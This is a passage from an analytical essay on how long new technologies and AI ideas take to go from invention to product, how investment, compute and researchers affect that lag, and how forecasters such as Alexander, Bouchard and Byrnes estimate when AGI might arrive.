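| Cathode-ray televisions, US | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 26 | 44 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 22 | 40 |
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 18 | 39 |
| Compact fluorescent bulbs, UK | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 5 | 32 |
| Mobile phones, US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 13 | 29 |
| Video recorders, UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 19 | 27 |
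| Lithium-ion batteries, world | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 12 | 27 |
| LED lights, UK | 1992 | 2002 | Not by 2016 | 10 | Over 24 |
| Cash machines and cards, UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 7 | 22 |
| LCD televisions, world | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 5 | 20 |

The median total is 32 years. This is probably a little low, because Gross and colleagues counted LED lights as taking 24 years even though LEDs made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016. If LEDs took longer than 32 years, the median would rise, to at most 39 years. The sample also has survivorship bias, because the team deliberately left out failed technologies.

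The car's delay is a surprisingly long 69 years because of the 20% threshold. Americans had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, the highest number on record, and first reached a fifth of that number in 1954. Cars were common long before then, but their number kept growing along with the country's population and incomes.

The total includes years of adoption, so it is too long to use as an engineering lag. The time from invention to first sale is a closer match, with a median of 18 years. The AI ideas compared earlier also took a median of 18 years from first statement to first product, or 16.5 years from first working demonstration. The 16.5-year figure is the fairer comparison because Gross and colleagues start from a working prototype. For example, they date solar power from the silicon cell of 1954, although scientists had known since the late 1870s that light could produce electricity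 in selenium.

### How much the dates can move

Another study covers some of the same technologies and dates them differently. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, recorded the first significant prototype or demonstration of each technology and the first commercial use that led to a series of products. Five technologies appear in both studies:

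| Technology | Gross and colleagues | Bento and Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1885 to 1908, 23 years | 1873 to 1888, 15 years |
| Wind power | 1957 to 1979, 22 years | 1887 to 1977, 90 years |
| Nuclear power | 1941 to 1959, 18 years | 1951 to 1954, 3 years |
| Mobile phones | 1970 to 1983, 13 years | 1946 to 1979, 33 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulbs | 1976 to 1981, 5 years | 1973 to 1980, 7 years |

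Both sets of dates are defensible. For cars, Gross and colleagues treat Ford's Model T as the first product, while Bento and Wilson start with a steam vehicle and count early sales of Benz's cars. The two studies' dates for when wind power became a commercial product are close, but their dates for its invention are 70 years apart. Inventions outside AI therefore have the same problem as backpropagation, whose lag depends heavily on which earlier work a historian chooses as the starting point.

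Bento and Wilson give both dates for 12 of their 16 technologies. The median interval is again 18 years, but the intervals range from three years for nuclear power to 90 for wind, and this wide range is better established than the median. The two medians match partly by luck, since the individual dates can shift considerably, and the two samples overlap.

Consumer products may have taken longer than energy technologies. In *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, Agarwal and Bayus (2002) studied consumer and industrial products launched in the United States over 150 years. Bento and Wilson cite their finding that 30 products took an average of 30 years from invention to commercialisation. Part of the difference comes from comparing a mean with a median, because a few very slow cases can raise a mean a lot. The 12 energy technologies have a mean of 28 years and a median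 of 18.

### After the first sale

The same 30 products took another 14 years, on average, before their sales rose sharply. Agarwal and Bayus argue that the first versions of a product are primitive, and that sales grow when new firms enter the market and improve the product. Agarwal said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?* that price itself was unimportant, although companies often expect sales to rise sharply once the price falls far enough.

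Bento and Wilson measured a similar stage, which they call the formative phase. It runs from the first commercial use that led to a series of products until 2.5% of potential buyers have adopted the technology. It lasted 22 years on average, with a median of 20, and ranged from four years for a method of refining oil to 85 for stationary steam engines. The phase begins when the product is already on the market, so the 22-year average does not measure how long an invention takes to get there, although people sometimes quote it that way.

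A technology can have a short engineering lag and still spread slowly, as the steam engine did. Thomas Newcomen's engine worked in 1712 and was in repeated commercial use by 1717, so its engineering lag was about five years, but it didn't reach 2.5% of its potential market until 1802. Bento and Wilson explain that many industries can use general-purpose technologies like this one only after other inventions have been made.

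Economists have also measured how long technologies take to reach other countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. The data covered 166 countries over two centuries.

They inferred most of these arrival dates from the pattern of later growth instead of looking them up. Use of a technology tends to grow quickly just after it arrives and more slowly later. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, write a simple version of the relationship, which in plainer notation is

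log of use = a + b × t + c × ln(t − D)

Here t is the number of years since the invention, D is the country's adoption lag, and a, b and c are numbers that the researchers fit to the data. Suppose the invention is 20 years old. In a country that the technology reached after 10 years, the last term grows by c × ln(11/10), or about 0.10c, over the next year. In a country that it reached after 18 years, the term grows by c × ln(3/2), or about 0.41c. Faster growth at the same date therefore indicates that the technology arrived later.

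The estimates vary widely. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) reported a mean delay of 47 years and a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variance and differences between countries for 18%. The method gave precise and plausible results for only two-thirds of the combinations of technology and country.

Comin and Hobijn also found that countries adopted newer technologies faster. According to the earlier version, this acceleration ran through the whole two centuries, so it began long before computers. Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The real fall may be smaller, because the countries slowest to adopt recent technologies have not done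 so yet.

Other studies disagree about whether the early stages have also sped up. Bento and Wilson saw no clear trend towards shorter formative phases. Gross and colleagues thought the newer products in their sample had generally moved faster, but considered the sample too small to confirm it.

These delays are weak evidence about when somebody will first build AGI. The 45-year average includes many countries far from where the inventors worked, while the date of AGI depends on the first place to succeed. A forecaster who adds 45 years to the discovery date of a new AI idea is including the time the technology takes to spread to other countries.

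### Whether AI belongs in this reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the one being forecast. The usual argument for leaving other technologies out of AI's reference class is that software spreads more easily. A software company can copy a finished program at almost no cost and send it to phones and computers that people already own, while a car company must build every car in a factory.

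Software is easy to copy, but this mainly speeds up adoption, and only to a limited extent. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up once it is well engineered. Some firms wait to see how the software works for others, and some don't want to change how they operate. His figure is a general judgement rather than a count, but it fits the low share of working hours in which Americans use generative AI.

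AI ideas and physical inventions have had similar median lags between idea and product, even though software is easier to distribute. Easy distribution helps only at the end, once engineers have a program worth copying. A company can then add a new model to an existing service, as Google did with BERT. Solar cells couldn't be deployed as easily once they worked. Bell Laboratories was powering telephone lines in Georgia with its cells by 1955, but Germany's first commercial solar plants to supply the grid came 36 years later.

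Large AI models also need chips and a great deal of electricity, and power stations are among the slowest technologies in these studies. Gross and colleagues report a median of 43 years from invention to wide use for the four ways of generating electricity, compared with 27 for the other nine technologies. They suggest this is because power stations last for decades, which delays their replacement, and because engineers need time to build larger ones. Existing power stations can supply data centres, so a new AI idea would not depend on inventing a new kind, though it might be delayed a few years by the need for a new kind of chip.

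The length of the delay probably depends more on whether a technology fits into existing systems than on whether it is software. In Gross and colleagues' study, products that replaced something familiar, such as LCD televisions, took a median of 10 years from invention to first sale. Entirely new products, such as cars and video recorders, took 21 years, and electricity generation took 24. Bento and Wilson found the same pattern after the first sale. Formative phases averaged 17 years for technologies that could easily replace existing ones and 31 years for those that could not. This evidence is weak because each group contains only four to six technologies. Bento and Wilson also sorted theirs by judgement and used a lenient statistical test.

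A new AI method that ran on current chips and worked inside an existing chatbot would most resemble the replacement products, so their range of 5 to 13 years from prototype to first sale is the most relevant figure from outside AI. That range excludes the time between the first statement of an idea and a working prototype, which was long for several AI ideas. A method that needed unusual hardware would be closer to the new products, so the longer figures would apply.

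Nuclear power, jet aircraft and the oil-refining method all had short formative phases for such large and complex systems. Bento and Wilson attribute this to the Second World War and its aftermath, when military buyers cared little about price and companies shared their patents. If governments or companies wanted AGI as urgently, these three cases might be better precedents than the average technology, although their figures, too, start only once a product exists.

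## Whether money, computing power and researchers shorten the delay

Companies invested about 40 times as much in AI in 2025 as in 2013, and the largest known training run used about a billion times as much compute as AlexNet's. More money can shorten the time it takes to turn a known idea into working technology, because it pays for chips, engineers and experiments. It shortens the wait for a new discovery only if some of it reaches people who are pursuing the right approach.

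### How much the inputs have grown

| Input | Early figure | Latest figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for a leading training run | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (AlexNet, 2012) | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, 2025) | About a billion-fold |
| Corporate investment in AI | $14.6 billion (2013) | $581.7 billion (2025) | 40-fold |
| Papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | About 1,500 (2012) | 21,575 (2025) | About 14-fold |

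The investment figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). They overstate spending on research, because $214 billion of the 2025 total went to mergers and acquisitions, which mostly change who owns a company. The total fell from $361 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023, then nearly tripled by 2025.

Compute has grown more steadily. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance each dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives roughly the fivefold growth, so most of it came from bigger budgets. If budgets stopped growing, better chips alone would raise training compute by only about half each year.

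The largest training run Epoch AI could estimate by July 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4. Companies publish little about their newest models, so some later runs may have been larger.

Growth in compute may soon slow. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the world's supply of chips, but Epoch AI warns that within a few years they could be using so much of that supply that their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production much further would require drastic economic changes.

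The number of AI researchers is harder to measure. Conference submissions overstate its growth if each researcher now writes more papers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, but these totals include salespeople and managers as well as researchers.

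### Recent ideas and the engineering lag

Three recent improvements to LLMs went from publication to regular use in less than a year.

| Idea | First published | In regular use by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | March 2023, in PyTorch 2.0 | At most 10 months |
| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | May 2024, in DeepSeek-V2 | None |
| Muon | October 2024 | July 2025, in Kimi K2 | 9 months |

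FlashAttention, by Tri Dao and colleagues, moves less data by calculating attention in blocks small enough to fit in a GPU's fastest memory. PyTorch is the software most researchers use to build neural networks. Once it included FlashAttention, programmers could use the method without writing GPU code.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention reduces the memory an LLM needs while it generates text. An LLM normally stores a key and a value for every earlier token. DeepSeek's method stores one shorter list of numbers per token and computes the keys and values from it. The company reported that this storage was 93% smaller than in its previous model. DeepSeek announced the method together with a model that used it, so the lag from publication is zero, but its engineers had already done the work in private. As companies publish less, lags measured from publication will increasingly leave out early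 engineering work.

Muon is an optimiser, a rule for turning the slopes from backpropagation into weight changes. It treats each grid of weight changes as a whole and evens it out so that a few directions do not dominate. Keller Jordan introduced it in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Moonshot AI then tested it on a larger model and reported that it needed about half as much compute as the usual optimiser. When the company scaled up to Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, some attention scores grew large enough to threaten the training run. Engineers added a step that shrinks the relevant weights when this happens.

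Money and existing infrastructure helped. A company could test each idea on a small model, then swap it in for one component and keep the rest of its software. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. An engineer with that much compute can try many versions of an idea at once.

These three cases are still a poor guide to how long a conceptual breakthrough would take to reach use. All three improve the transformer or its training, and they are on the list because companies adopted them, so recent ideas that take longer cannot appear yet. The same boom did not bring capsule networks or neural Turing machines into wide use.

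Some steps also take time regardless of budget. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. A new idea that needed more compute than any company owned would be delayed at least that long, unless several companies pooled their machines.

### The idea production function

Economists describe the effect of research on progress with an idea production function. A common form is

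growth rate of technology = θ × R^λ / A^β

Here R is research effort, A is the level the technology has reached, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter". The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the technology improves.

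Suppose both exponents are 0.5. Doubling the research effort then multiplies the rate of progress by √2, or 1.41, and quadrupling it doubles the rate. Each doubling of A divides the rate by 1.41, so a field with a fixed number of researchers slows down as its technology improves. To keep the same pace, it would have to double its research effort every time the technology doubles.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen in several industries, including agriculture and medicine. In computer chips, the density of transistors kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

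AI may follow the same rule. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort behind them, including compute, have each roughly tripled every year. Steady growth at equal rates implies that λ and β are equal, as in the example, but does not determine their size. The efficiency estimate is rough, and other studies they cite put the growth anywhere from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending partly on the scale of the models and on which improvements count.

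Both sets of figures measure improvement along a known scale, such as transistors per chip or compute per unit of performance, whereas a missing conceptual breakthrough is a single event. One can apply the function to a breakthrough by assuming that research effort sets the chance of finding the idea each year. If that chance stays at 5%, the idea is more likely than not to appear within 14 years. If effort doubles every year and λ is 0.5, the annual chance rises from 5% in the first year to 28% in the sixth, and that time falls from 14 years to six.

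That large reduction requires 32 times as many researchers by the sixth year, or an equivalent increase in their other resources. The calculation also assumes that the new researchers look for the missing idea. If they all work on improving LLMs and the idea lies elsewhere, the chance stays at 5%.

### Limits to parallel research

The function implausibly implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any amount of time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process.

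Trammell identifies two limits on how much additional chips and researchers can speed up AI research. First, some experiments have to be done in sequence. If an idea needs ten week-long rounds of testing, each designed using the results of the last, the work takes at least ten weeks. More chips let a team test more versions in each round, but only faster chips or shorter tests can reduce the ten weeks. Second, researchers in a large group have to coordinate to avoid repeating each other's work and to learn from and combine their results.

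He proposes that useful research effort equals either the available researchers and equipment or the amount that existing tools can coordinate, whichever is smaller. He thinks a shortage of researchers and equipment was usually the tighter limit in the past. His main concern is AI systems that do research, because their number could grow much faster than a human workforce. Progress might then accelerate as the standard models predict, accelerate more slowly, or settle at a higher steady rate, depending on how quickly the coordinating tools improve.

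This argument is about what models leave out, and nobody has measured the limit. To find it, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

Conceptual breakthroughs may also depend on a long series of earlier ones. The transformer, for example, came three years after attention. More people working on translation in 2014 might have shortened the gap. But the transformer was much easier to think of once attention had worked, so doubling the number of researchers would probably not have halved the total time.

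### Whether researchers can replace compute

A company short of computing power could hire more researchers to design better experiments, so that fewer are wasted. Whether this works depends on how far researchers can substitute for computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well people and compute can replace each other, using the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so if people and compute are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the strength of that response. People and compute can largely replace each other if σ is above 1, while at 0 extra people achieve nothing without extra compute.

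Their first model gave σ = 2.58, which means that if wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses about six times (2^2.58) as much compute per employee. This suggests that research could continue quite well with more people and the same chips.

The second model counts experiments close to the size of a leading AI model instead of raw compute. Compute became cheaper, but leading AI models grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. The estimate was σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers make no progress without such experiments.

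The two answers differ greatly, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They estimated many of the wages from job adverts and salary websites, and could not separate researchers from other staff. They also assumed that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training. If the true ratio was different but constant, σ would not change, but if it varied, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments implies a very different ratio, though the two figures may define research differently.

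Which of the two models better fits a new idea depends on the scale at which the idea's advantage first appears. About half of the innovations Barnett examined needed little compute, so more people could look for similar ideas without a huge data centre. An idea whose advantage appears only in very large AI models fits the second model better.

### Large fields and neglected directions

As a field grows, its citations can also concentrate on papers that are already well known. For *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000. Chu and Evans argue that readers facing too many new papers fall back on famous ones, which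 makes it hard for a new idea to get enough attention to spread.

Citations are an indirect measure of attention, since researchers may cite a famous paper out of habit while working on something new. Ideas can also be neglected in a small field, as backpropagation was at first.

In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos looked for the same problem in AI. They used a program to sort the abstracts of AI papers from a large preprint archive into several hundred topics, then measured how evenly the papers were spread across the topics and how much the topics differed. Diversity rose strongly after 2012, but by most of their measures it stagnated from 2017, even though 60% of the papers appeared after 2018.

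Papers with company authors covered a less diverse range of topics than other papers, even when the team compared random samples of the same size. Companies concentrated on deep learning, computer vision, language and advertising, and did less work on symbolic methods and evolutionary algorithms. This matters because companies also have the most compute. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were also among the narrowest institutions in the study.

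The title is rightly phrased as a question. The study found stagnation rather than a decline, and when the team compared individual organisations, many of the differences between companies and universities were too small to be sure of. Concentration on LLMs has probably increased since the data end in August 2020, but the study cannot show this because it stops more than two years before ChatGPT.

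Investors have begun to fund alternative approaches to AI. Yann LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to develop world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. World Labs, led by the ImageNet researcher Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion in February 2026 for models that represent three-dimensional spaces. Unconventional AI raised $475 million in December 2025 to design a new kind of computer for AI, which could help ideas that run badly on GPUs.

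Together these sums equal about 0.7% of the $345 billion of private investment that Stanford HAI counted in 2025. Anysphere, which sells an AI coding assistant, raised $2.3 billion in one round that November, more than AMI Labs and World Labs combined.

However, the absolute amounts matter more than the share. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, $1.03 billion would pay for the main training of DeepSeek-V3 about 180 times, which is enough to test a new method at a much larger scale than most academic experiments. The funding is also evidence against Scott Alexander's prediction that companies would not risk money on other paradigms while LLMs kept improving, although he was right about where most of the money would go.

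The founders of these companies were already famous or had built successful businesses, so their funding does not show that an unknown researcher with an unfashionable idea could raise enough money for a large test. Several ideas in this history came from such researchers, including Linnainmaa and Werbos, who were students at the time.

### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems could increase research effort without more people. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that its Claude models made them about four times as productive, and the company reported an eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code each engineer merged per day. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. These are the developers' own figures, and none of them directly measures new ideas. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation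 that tests AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Spreading Anthropic's fourfold gain, which they consider too high, over the 16 points between two Claude models gives about 9% per point. They think the gain per point is rising, so it could reach 15% later. But they also expect AI agents to be better at improving measurable things, such as training speed, than at making major breakthroughs. If they are right, agents will shorten the engineering lag before they do much to shorten the discovery wait.

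## Forecasts for AGI that needs a new idea

The case histories are poor evidence about how long it takes to discover a new idea, so forecasters who think AGI needs one have to estimate the wait in other ways. Their estimates vary widely. Scott Alexander's rule gives an even chance that an idea as big as the transformer will appear within nine years. Steven Byrnes expects AGI in "probably 5–25 years". Yarrow Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by 2032, by any route, below 0.1%.

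### Who thinks an idea is missing

Yann LeCun told an audience in Paris on 16 September 2026 that LLMs are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He had called them a dead end in July, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He favours world models that use JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which builds an internal representation of its surroundings instead of predicting the next word.

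Gary Marcus has held a similar view since at least 2022, when he answered "probably so" to the question in the title of *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, said in 2025 that the age of scaling was over and an age of fundamental research had begun. According to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, he thinks deep networks are too poor at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations.

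The same essay cites a 2025 survey from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in which 76% of AI experts thought scaling was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. This is weaker support for long timelines than it looks, because someone who gives scaling a 20% chance could fairly answer "unlikely". Some respondents may also have expected LLMs with modest additions to reach AGI.

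None of this shows how many ideas are missing. LeCun published his plan in 2022, so if he is right, researchers may already have the main idea and only need to make it work. Sutskever describes a problem without a known solution. Byrnes thinks researchers lack one central algorithm, the one the human cortex uses to learn.

### Alexander's waiting-time rule

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, Alexander uses the age of earlier advances to estimate how long the next one will take to discover. The transformer was nine years old and modern deep learning was 16. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. By this rule, the next idea as big as the transformer should take about nine more years, and the next one as big as deep learning about 16.

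In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander explains the law with a geyser. If a sign says that the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, a visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should not expect an eruption in the next hour, because arriving at the very end of such a long cycle would be a huge coincidence. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, another within the hour is quite likely.

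The rule follows from treating today as a random moment in the gap between two big ideas. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the last idea came t years ago and the next comes x years from now, that share is t / (t + x). The next idea comes within x years only if the true share is larger than this, so the chance is

P = 1 − t / (t + x) = x / (t + x)

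With t = 9, the next idea as big as the transformer has a 25% chance (3/12) of arriving within three years and a 50% chance (9/18) within nine. An idea as big as deep learning has a 24% chance (5/21) of arriving within five years. Alexander points out that people who expect LLMs to become AGI also think it will take about three to five years. But he is comparing their main forecast with the early end of his own. The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized idea takes more than 27 years, and a 10% chance that it takes more than 81.

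*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reaches the same formula in another way. Suppose a new idea has the same chance of arriving every year, but nobody knows that chance. If forecasters knew it was 5%, nine years without an idea would make no difference, and the median wait would still be 14 years. Because they don't know the chance, each year without an idea is evidence that it is low. If every yearly chance up to some limit seemed equally likely at first, the forecast approaches x / (t + x) as the wait grows.

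The forecast date therefore gets later the longer we go without a comparable idea. If none has appeared by 2033, t will be 16 and the median date will have moved from 2035 to 2049. This shift is reasonable for someone who is still learning how rare such ideas are. The same reasoning would be wrong for a bus that comes every 20 minutes, because a passenger who has waited 17 minutes should expect it soon.

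### Adding the engineering lag

Alexander's waiting times end when somebody finds the idea. If engineers then need L years to build a finished system, the idea has to arrive within x − L years, and the chance becomes

P = (x − L) / (t + x − L)

This table gives the chance of a finished AGI system by 2036. Each row assumes that a different advance from Alexander's list was the last one as big as the new idea AGI needs.

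| Last comparable idea | Years ago | L = 0 | L = 2 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 83% | 80% | 71% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 53% | 47% | 36% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 38% | 33% | 24% |
| Multilayer network, 1967 | 59 | 14% | 12% | 8% |

A lag of two years is close to the time the transformer took to reach Google Search. Five years is close to the median for AI ideas when counted from a later, more complete version. The median from the first statement of an idea is 18 years, and with a lag that long, AGI would have no chance of arriving within ten years unless somebody has already found the idea it needs.

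### How far to trust the rule

The result depends more on the choice of advance than on these lags. With a two-year lag, changing the advance moves the result from 80% to 12%. Alexander chose the transformer and deep learning because LeCun and Marcus usually say that AI took a wrong turn with LLMs. That is a sensible reading of their views, but someone who thinks AGI needs an idea as basic as the multilayer network would use the bottom row.

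The rule would also have produced large errors in the past. Alexander's list has a gap from 1967 to 2010. In 1980, the rule would have given 1993 as the date of the next advance, 17 years too early. In 2000, it would have given 2033, 23 years too late. Ord shows that over a whole gap of any length, half of such estimates will be too high and half too low. The rule is therefore unbiased in one sense, but any single estimate can be very wrong.

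Ord also warns that the formula generally stops holding once a forecaster knows anything more about the process. Alexander recommends Lindy's law only "in conditions of true ignorance". AI forecasters know more than that, including the lengths of the earlier gaps and the growth in researchers and money. Alexander thinks that more researchers, and later help from AI, will more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find, so he treats the rule's waiting times as an upper bound. He would be right only if enough of the new effort went into the right approaches.

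The next big idea may also be the wrong one for AGI. Alexander's list contains only ideas that led to LLMs. Someone waiting in 2013 for the transformer, the idea that would make chatbots work, would first have seen two other important ideas, adversarial networks in 2014 and diffusion models in 2015. If the next idea has a one-in-three chance of being what AGI needs, the 53% in the table falls to about 18%, or slightly more because a second big idea could arrive within the decade. If AGI needs two ideas and the searches are independent, the chance of finding both within ten years is 0.53 × 0.53, or 28%.

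The formula can also be wrong in the other direction, because it assumes nobody has found the idea yet. If LeCun is right about his plan, only the engineering remains.

### Bouchard and Byrnes on seven years

In October 2025 Byrnes challenged Bouchard's claim that a new paradigm was extremely unlikely to become AGI within seven years of its conception. Bouchard counts a system as AGI only if it matches people in reliability, creativity, adaptability and the number of examples it needs to learn something.

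Byrnes, who also thinks LLMs will never become AGI, replied by pointing to the history of LLMs. In 2018 they were little more than a paper or two. Seven years later, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them, researchers had posted about 40,000 papers, and the models could solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Predicting this in 2018 would have sounded absurd. He suggested starting from roughly even odds that a new paradigm would take seven years or less.

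Bouchard answered that LLMs had still not become AGI after those seven years. If they were on the way to AGI, believers in short timelines thought they needed another two to seven years, for a total of nine to 14. If they were not, their progress showed only that a lot can happen in seven years, which Bouchard already accepted. The objection is fair, because Byrnes's example shows only that an obscure method can become a major technology in seven years, and neither of them had an example of a method becoming AGI.

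They also disagreed about tools. Byrnes argued that a new paradigm would start with far more computing power, better software and many experts in running programs across thousands of chips, all of which were scarce in 2018. Bouchard noted that PyTorch was already public by then. Byrnes said he meant how much such tools had improved, citing a 2023 feature that can double a program's speed. Another commenter objected that engineers had tuned these tools for current methods. Byrnes replied that software written for "big data" around 2010 to 2015 had later helped deep learning, and Bouchard agreed that general tools of that kind would carry over. Tools made for deep learning would help LeCun's approach more than an approach that abandoned neural networks.

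Bouchard's counterexample was the roughly 41 years between backpropagation in 1970 and AlexNet. Much of that time was spent waiting for chips and data, so it is weak evidence that engineering would be slow today, though better evidence that an important idea can be neglected. Bouchard thought whoever wrote the crucial paper might be unable to get funding and have moved on to building chatbots for drive-through restaurants. Richard Sutton, despite his fame, had said that money for fundamental AI research was hard to find. Investors have since backed LeCun, but few researchers are as well known.

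Bouchard's strongest evidence came from people with a plan. In 2024 LeCun said that his plan would take "at least a decade and probably much more" to reach human-level AI, which would be at least 12 years after his 2022 paper. Sutton, who published a different plan in 2022, gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, though it was unclear whether he meant being able to build it. Bouchard suggested that both men might be too optimistic about their own work, but they could also be too pessimistic, as AI researchers have sometimes been.

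Much of the disagreement was about when to start counting. Byrnes agreed that the path from the first obscure paper to superintelligence takes much longer than seven years. He disagreed only about the time from the last obscure paper, after which the approach is too impressive to ignore. In the AI cases, too, the lag depends on whether it is counted from an idea's first statement or from its first win over rivals.

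Bouchard's and Byrnes's probabilities may be closer than they appear. Bouchard gave no number for the seven-year claim and said it rested on intuition. Byrnes wrote that he would not have replied to an estimate of "less than 20%", and his own median date for AGI is somewhat later than 2032.

### From apparent irrelevance to superintelligence

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes makes the much bolder prediction that the final stage, from an approach that seems irrelevant to AGI to superintelligence, will take at most two years. He thinks it might take no time at all, because a single training run could be enough. He guesses that this stage will require 0 to 30 person-years of work.

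He gives several reasons:

- **The core is simple.** The cortex repeats roughly the same structure about 100 million times, and its design has to fit into a fairly small genome. The same brain learned farming, physics and computing without a redesign.
- **Most of the work comes early.** LLMs became useful quickly by imitating human text. Byrnes expects the new system to learn more as AlphaZero did, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which started from random play and had no human games to copy. Getting such a system to a skilled human level is hard, but he thinks going further takes little extra work.
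- **Improvements are easy to add.** Once the system works, developers can make it bigger, run it faster and copy it. If they get stuck, they can look for tricks in about 100,000 neuroscience papers.
- **Training is short.** He expects a run to take a couple of weeks, because researchers would speed up the method while it still seemed unimportant.

He also argues that anyone who expects slow progress has to name an obstacle that would keep a system that can already do impressive things from reaching superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one.

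A commenter on the essay suggested that inefficiency could be an obstacle. The first working version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain to learn the same things, and closing that gap could take years. Long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody would use a large data centre to train a weaker version that could automate much of AI research. Developers could also combine early versions with LLMs or train them on human text, so the new method would join the existing trend more gradually.

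The commenter also did not think that a simple core implied quick engineering, since modern LLMs took years to develop even though a 30-page guide could explain most of how they work. In a July 2026 addition to the essay, Byrnes replied to a related argument about the many small improvements that LLMs needed. He thinks LLMs needed them mostly because they depend on huge amounts of data and computation, which a brainlike system would not. His reply holds only if such a system could learn with one gaming chip, as he believes, and nobody has built one to test this.

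The history of Go programs partly supports both sides. Programs took years to get from strong amateur play to beating Lee Sedol, but AlphaGo went from beating the European champion to beating Lee in five months. The commenter estimated that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one. That increase is modest if the method runs on one chip but expensive if it already fills a data centre.

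Among the AI cases, diffusion models match Byrnes's pattern most closely. They were neglected for years, then appeared in a public product within two years of producing their first excellent images. Before that release, however, engineers had to add text guidance, captioned images and much more computing power. Byrnes expects a general learning system to acquire such extra abilities by itself, as a person does, so he would not consider this a fair comparison.

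His view is hard to test in advance. He expects the winning approach to look like a minor research topic until shortly before it succeeds, so a lack of impressive results today fits his forecast as well as Bouchard's.
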